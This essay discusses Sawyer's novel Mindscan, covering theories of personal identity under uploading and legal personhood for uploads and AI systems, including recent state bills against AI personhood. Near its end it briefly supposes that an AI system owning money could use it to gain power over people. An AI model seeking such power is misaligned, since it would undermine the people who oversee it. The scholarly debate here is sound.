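Parfit thought that having such a replica was about as good as ordinary survival. He argued from another case, in which surgeons move each half of a person's brain into a different body and both patients wake up with the old memories. The original person can't be identical to both patients, since they are two people. Yet if only one operation had worked, most believers in psychological continuity would say that the person had survived, and it would be odd if the success of the second operation turned survival into death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological connection, which he called *relation R*, rather than identity. A person can have this relation to two successors at once.

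This reply is compatible with the reduplication argument. Parfit could agree that the uploaded Jake isn't identical to the man before the scan and still say that Jake has no reason to care. Chalmers considers this reply the best one available to an optimist about uploading.

Parfit's view is good news for Jake before the scan, since he can look forward to continuing as two men, one of them free of the disease. It is less comforting to the original Jake afterwards, because the upload carries on everything up to the scan and nothing since. The view suits Immortex's usual customers much better, because an old woman who dies a week after her scan loses only a week that nobody else will remember. Once the surgeon has cured him, Jake stands to spend forty years on the Moon, and a man in Toronto who remembers his childhood is poor compensation for that.

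Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, prefers to keep the word "identity" but make it a relation that runs only backwards in time. Each of the two can ask who he used to be, and for both the answer is Jake, but it is a mistake to ask which of them Jake will become. This blocks the third step of the reduplication argument, since two people can share a past without being identical to each other. Wiley acknowledges that it also breaks a rule that identity obeys everywhere else, and his disagreement with Parfit then seems to be mostly about words.

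Wiley's practical advice is harder to accept. On his view, Jake's complaint is that one branch woke up disappointed, and people who want to avoid that should insist on a scan that destroys the body. If they don't get what they asked for, Wiley says, "it is a matter for the lawyers, not the philosophers." Had Jake followed this advice, nobody would have woken up doomed in the tube, but the surgeon would also have had no patient to cure.

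### Does it matter that both men feel like Jake?

Both Jakes remember their father's stroke, and both are sure of who they are. Bergstresser's review of the novel asks whether continuous memory of being a self is the same as being the same self, and leaves the question open. But she points out, in response to Immortex's argument about atoms, that people still remember their childhoods, which suggests that memory has some bearing on identity.

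Bhandari argues firmly that the uploaded Jake is not the man who was scanned. She reads the novel as a warning that uploading is an "identity illusion", a term she takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Our sense of being the same person is normally reliable, but copying can fool it as an optical illusion fools the eye. In Agar's example, aliens secretly scan people on Earth and experiment on duplicates near the star Betelgeuse. Hardly anyone would say that the people on Earth are also suffering near Betelgeuse. Bhandari concludes that this kind of enhancement benefits the copy but not the person who was afraid of dying.

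She is right that the uploaded Jake's confidence proves nothing, but Wiley shows that the original's doesn't either. The original Jake decides that he isn't the copy because he is still in the same place. Suppose Immortex had put a virtual-reality headset on him and woken the upload in a perfect imitation of the scanning room. If their other senses were fooled too, each would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which body he was in. Even when Jake correctly concludes that he has the old body, he hasn't shown that having it makes him Jake.

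So "illusion" is the right word only if there is some independent reason to think that the upload isn't Jake. Bhandari's main reason, continuity in space and time, is Schneider's. A sentence about reduplication that Bhandari credits to Agar has a page number from Schneider's chapter, so it shouldn't count as a second opinion. Bhandari's other reason comes from Stephen Cave, who writes about stories of immortality and holds that other people's recognition helps to make us who we are. That idea describes the uploaded Jake's miserable evening at Rebecca's penthouse very well, but it is less convincing as a test of identity, because he would become more or less Jake depending on how readily his friends recognized him.

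### Was it a reasonable choice?

Chalmers, who cites *Mindscan* in a note as a fictional exploration of uploading, has no settled view on this question. He separates two questions that Jake treated as one: whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be him. Chalmers thinks an upload probably would be conscious. Wang (2026) argues that this is no comfort, because the consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". But that assumes the upload would not be the same person. Chalmers leans towards thinking it would be, though he says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He would happily be uploaded gradually, but Immortex doesn't offer that.

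When the original survives, Chalmers finds it natural to say that the biological man keeps his possessions and friends, and that the upload has some rights but no claim to these. He also sees that Parfit's view makes this awkward, because if the man who was scanned survives equally as both, it is unclear why only one of them should keep the possessions.

Other philosophers also disagree. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent thought that someone rebuilt from new matter by a teleporter would survive and 31 per cent thought they would die. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. A little over half of respondents thought the person would die, and a little over a quarter thought they would survive.

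Schneider is more cautious than the word "impostor" suggests. In the same book, *Artificial You*, she recommends "metaphysical humility" about radical changes to the brain, and Turner and Schneider repeat the advice. No experiment could decide between the theories, because the upload would behave the same way and insist that it was you whichever theory was true. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute, much as hospitals offer counselling before a genetic test. Sugiyama did tell Jake that there would be two of him, but a counsellor would have added that, according to many philosophers, the person who entered the tube would be the man who climbed out of it, not the upload.

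## What does the novel add to the debate on rights for digital minds?

*Mindscan* bears on the wider debate about *digital minds*, meaning any minds that run on computers, because it repeatedly separates the question of whether the uploaded Jake is really Jake from the question of whether he is a person at all. Who should get the house in Toronto depends on the first question, but whether anyone may own him, experiment on him or switch him off depends on the second, because a new person would need as much protection as an existing one.

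### A person, but not Karen

Suppose a court ruled that the uploaded Karen is a person, but a different one from Karen Bessarian. She would lose the estate, and the rest of her legal position would be odd. She would be less than a year old, and children can usually cancel the contracts they sign, so a publisher offering $100 million would risk losing the deal. She would not have Karen's citizenship, and because Immortex made the android in Canada, she would be in an American courtroom as a foreigner without papers. But she wouldn't owe Karen's debts, and nobody could prosecute her for anything Karen had done. A sensible judge would treat her as an adult, but would have to make up the rule.

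Her new books might also have no copyright. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, Marinotti and Lubin point out that the US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human being created it. A court could easily find that an android is a person without finding that she is human. Anyone could then print her next novel, even though she uploaded herself partly to keep her copyrights.

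But it would be far worse for the android Karen if the court ruled that she isn't a person. She would then be an expensive machine that the original Karen had bought, and Tyler inherits his mother's possessions. Unless the contract left ownership with Immortex, he would own her. He could sell her, or make her write *DinoWorld* sequels and keep the money. If she is a person, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids this whether or not she is Karen. Being a person therefore matters more to her than the estate, although the trial is about the estate.

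### Recognising a person and creating one

The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and sue. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that this is a poor model for a digital mind. A company is a *fictional* legal person, meaning that the law created it. Legislators give it whatever rights are convenient, and a court can dissolve it. A human being is a *non-fictional* legal person. The state recognises somebody who already exists, normally by registering a birth, and that person's basic rights don't depend on their being useful. Alexander and colleagues call this recognition *legal identity*. The law treats everything else, including dogs and present-day AI systems, as an object.

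Immortex's contract fits neither model, because a person's legal identity begins with registration, ends with a death certificate, and can't be transferred in between. The original Jake's situation on the Moon resembles *civil death*, an old punishment that took away a living person's rights. Alexander and colleagues say modern law no longer allows it. They write about AI systems, but applied to the novel, their scheme would let each original keep their identity until death and give each upload a new one. It would make the uploaded Karen a legal person and leave Tyler his inheritance.

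They base their argument on legal coherence rather than sympathy for machines. They think it is more coherent for the law to keep treating today's chatbots as objects, but not future systems that closely resemble humans. If people marry such systems or leave them money, treating them as objects would create something close to a class of slaves. Setting up companies to represent them wouldn't solve this, because the answer to slavery was to free the slaves rather than to form corporations with a controlling interest in them.

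The difficulty is deciding which systems qualify. Alexander and colleagues reply that lawyers have managed with hard definitions before. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed profoundly about what a refugee was, but still produced a definition that officials have used for 75 years. This is only partly reassuring, because the main doubt about machines is whether they can suffer. The drafters had no such doubt about refugees and were arguing about which people to protect.

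Chesterman (2026) is more reluctant in *From Slaves to Synths?*. He thinks most states could give AI systems legal personality, but none has to, and for now all of them should refrain. One reason to grant it would be convenience, since victims would have something to sue. He expects this to backfire because manufacturers would blame the machine, and a machine that owns nothing can't pay. The other reason would be moral worth, for which he wants a machine that demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does.

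The uploaded Karen does well by these standards. She can earn enough to pay damages, and she can explain herself at length. She could also meet a condition that the chimpanzee Tommy failed in 2014, when a New York court refused to treat him as a person because he couldn't take on legal duties. Karen can pay taxes and be a defendant. Neither she nor Tyler can prove that they have experiences. People usually give one another the benefit of the doubt because they have similar bodies and brains. Chesterman warns that they also imagine feelings in any machine with eyes and a voice. Immortex's androids have both, so a jury should be careful. Still, the best evidence for Karen's consciousness is that her brain copies one that was conscious, and that evidence would be just as strong if she didn't have a humanlike body.

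### Laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills against AI personhood in 12 American states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills into law.

Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", which surely includes an android with an artificial brain. Under this law, Tyler could have won without mentioning identical twins, since something that isn't a person can't be his mother. Karen's lawyer would have had to turn to the federal Constitution, because a state can't decide what "person" means there.

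The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–26 session, goes into more detail. It covers any machine that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computation. It also declares every AI system nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law, which would weaken any objection from Karen that she thinks rather than simulates thinking. The bill would void a marriage between two AI systems, so she couldn't marry the uploaded Jake. It would also bar AI systems from owning anything. Whatever an AI system earned would go to the person or company responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so Karen's $100 million could go to Immortex.

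AI Frontiers reports that the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said a donkey's ability to speak wouldn't make it human. That is a fair point about chatbots, for which fluent speech is weak evidence of an inner life. But Claggett wasn't thinking about uploads, and an upload that remembered raising a son would be a harder case.

Other states have similar proposals. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also declare AI non-sentient and exclude it from personhood. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel wants to stop people in Kentucky from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

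Pope Leo XIV has the same worry about liability. On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are tools, not persons. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him as saying that giving machines rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity." Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he also called for independent oversight and for remedies when AI does harm.

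This is a strong objection to letting a company register its product as a person and then blame the product for any harm, but it is much weaker against personhood for uploads. If the uploaded Jake ran somebody over, the victim would want to sue Jake, who is easy to identify and has a brewing fortune. Immortex should pay only if something it built had failed.

Legislators also don't have to take a position on consciousness to keep companies responsible. Most of the Ohio bill's sections on liability would work just as well if the sections on sentience and personhood were removed. AI Frontiers makes the broader case for waiting, citing the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. A system with goals and money has something to lose by breaking the law. But it could also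 use its money to gain power over people, and nobody yet knows which effect would be larger. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that the new laws close the question permanently. Until the laws are repealed, though, judges in those states have very little room to respond to new evidence.

### From uploads to AI systems

These laws will apply to AI systems long before they apply to anyone like Karen. Researchers have used a wiring map to run a much simplified simulation of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map in *Nature* of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A wiring map is not a working mind, and a human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

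Copying is the part of the novel that applies best to AI. Immortex sells each customer one copy, but only its own rules stop it from making more, and it breaks them. An AI company routinely makes copies and runs the same model in many conversations at once. AI Frontiers points out that if AI systems could vote, a single company could create as many voters as it liked. Before AI systems could vote, someone would have to decide whether to count the model, each running copy of it, or each conversation as one system. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that even if today's leading systems were conscious, their swarm-like nature would make it the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. The uploaded Jake, who hears other Jakes thinking, has a mild version of this problem.

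The doubt about consciousness also applies to AI systems, and it is greater for them. Hoel and Aguirre think current artificial neural networks are probably not conscious because of how they are built. That sort of argument supports an upload's claim to consciousness, since its design comes from a human brain. A chatbot's statements about itself are also weaker evidence than an upload's, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings and could describe them well without having any. Still, The Regulatory Review notes that the AI company Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain".

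The novel supports the conclusion that if the uploaded Karen is a person, being a machine can't be enough to disqualify someone, and Tennessee's "any type of machine" draws the line in the wrong place. Defenders of that wording have to explain what Karen lacks other than cells. It doesn't follow from Karen's case that a chatbot deserves rights.

A company may also own a digital mind, though Karen is luckier than most. In *Upload*, as JURIST describes it, living relatives pay a company called Horizen to keep the dead running, and an upload whose relatives stop paying may be deleted. The activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, not for the rights of existing uploads. Karen depends on Immortex for spare parts, but she can at least walk out of the building in her own body. An AI system usually runs on hardware that belongs to its developer or another business, and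 it can't leave as she can.

Karen's past doesn't carry over to an AI system, which has no childhood home, son, birth certificate or original on the Moon. Its case for rights is simpler because it isn't trying to take anybody's estate. The case is also less appealing, because an AI system would be asking for rights that nothing like it has ever had, while Karen asks to keep rights she remembers having for more than eighty years.

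### The secret copies of Jake

The novel's clearest wrong, Gabriel Smythe's secret experiments on copies of Jake, has nothing to do with inheritance. In the *Book Club Guide*, Sawyer asks whether these copies are "really human" and, if they aren't, what is wrong with gaining valuable knowledge from them.

If Smythe's copies of Jake are conscious, a great deal is wrong with experimenting on them. Each copy remembers lying down in the scanner to escape a brain disease and then finds himself a laboratory subject. Jake agreed to one copy, which was to go home and live his life, and not to these experiments. Even his agreement would not be enough, because the Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires that subjects consent and be free to stop, and Smythe's copies can do neither.

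The copies don't have to be Jake, or have a right to his name or house, to have a claim against Smythe. They need only be persons, or perhaps only be able to suffer, since the law already protects animals from cruelty without treating them as persons.

The knowledge was probably valuable, as the defence claims. An experimenter with a copied mind could start it from the same state a thousand times and change one thing each time, which no psychologist can do with volunteers. The results might help people with dementia, or people like Jake's father. But the same features make abuse easy, because the subjects cost almost nothing, Smythe can replace any he damages, and no family will report them missing. Jake finds out only because he can hear the copies, which would be unlikely to happen with real ones. Snyder found the novel sobering about the "potential horrors" of an experimental science of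 consciousness.

The defence also has a problem that the philosopher Peter Singer noticed in psychological experiments on animals. Experiments on subjects very unlike us may not tell us much about ourselves, and we shouldn't experiment on subjects very like us. Smythe could reply that the copies process information exactly as Jake did but feel nothing, and some philosophers hold something like this view. Immortex can't adopt it, because it sells its customers a conscious life in an android body. If the copies in the laboratory feel nothing, neither does the uploaded Karen, and her side has no case.

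Under a law like Tennessee's, the copies would have no claim of their own. The biological Jake might be able to sue over the theft of his scan, as a singer can sue over a bootleg recording, but the law would treat the copies as stolen property rather than as victims. A law that recognised the copies would still have to settle what to do with them once the experiments stopped. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a long pause might not violate an AI system's right to exist. If so, a court could halt the experiments at once, pause the copies and decide later what to do with them, as long as nobody deleted them in the meantime.

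### Who uses the novel?

*Mindscan* has had a modest influence, mostly in philosophy and through Schneider. Sawyer's web page for the novel lists two other books that discuss it. Gabriel McKee's *The Gospel According to Science Fiction* (2007) is about religion, and the novel prompted Donald Oakley to write *In Search of the Self* (2011). Literary scholars have reviewed *Mindscan*, and Bhandari's essay brings it into bioethics, where human enhancement is a standard topic.

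Lawyers have used other works of fiction. Marinotti and Lubin chose *Upload*, while Chesterman discusses *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's robots and the ban on thinking machines in *Dune*. Those stories are more famous than *Mindscan*, but unlike it, none of them includes a probate case.
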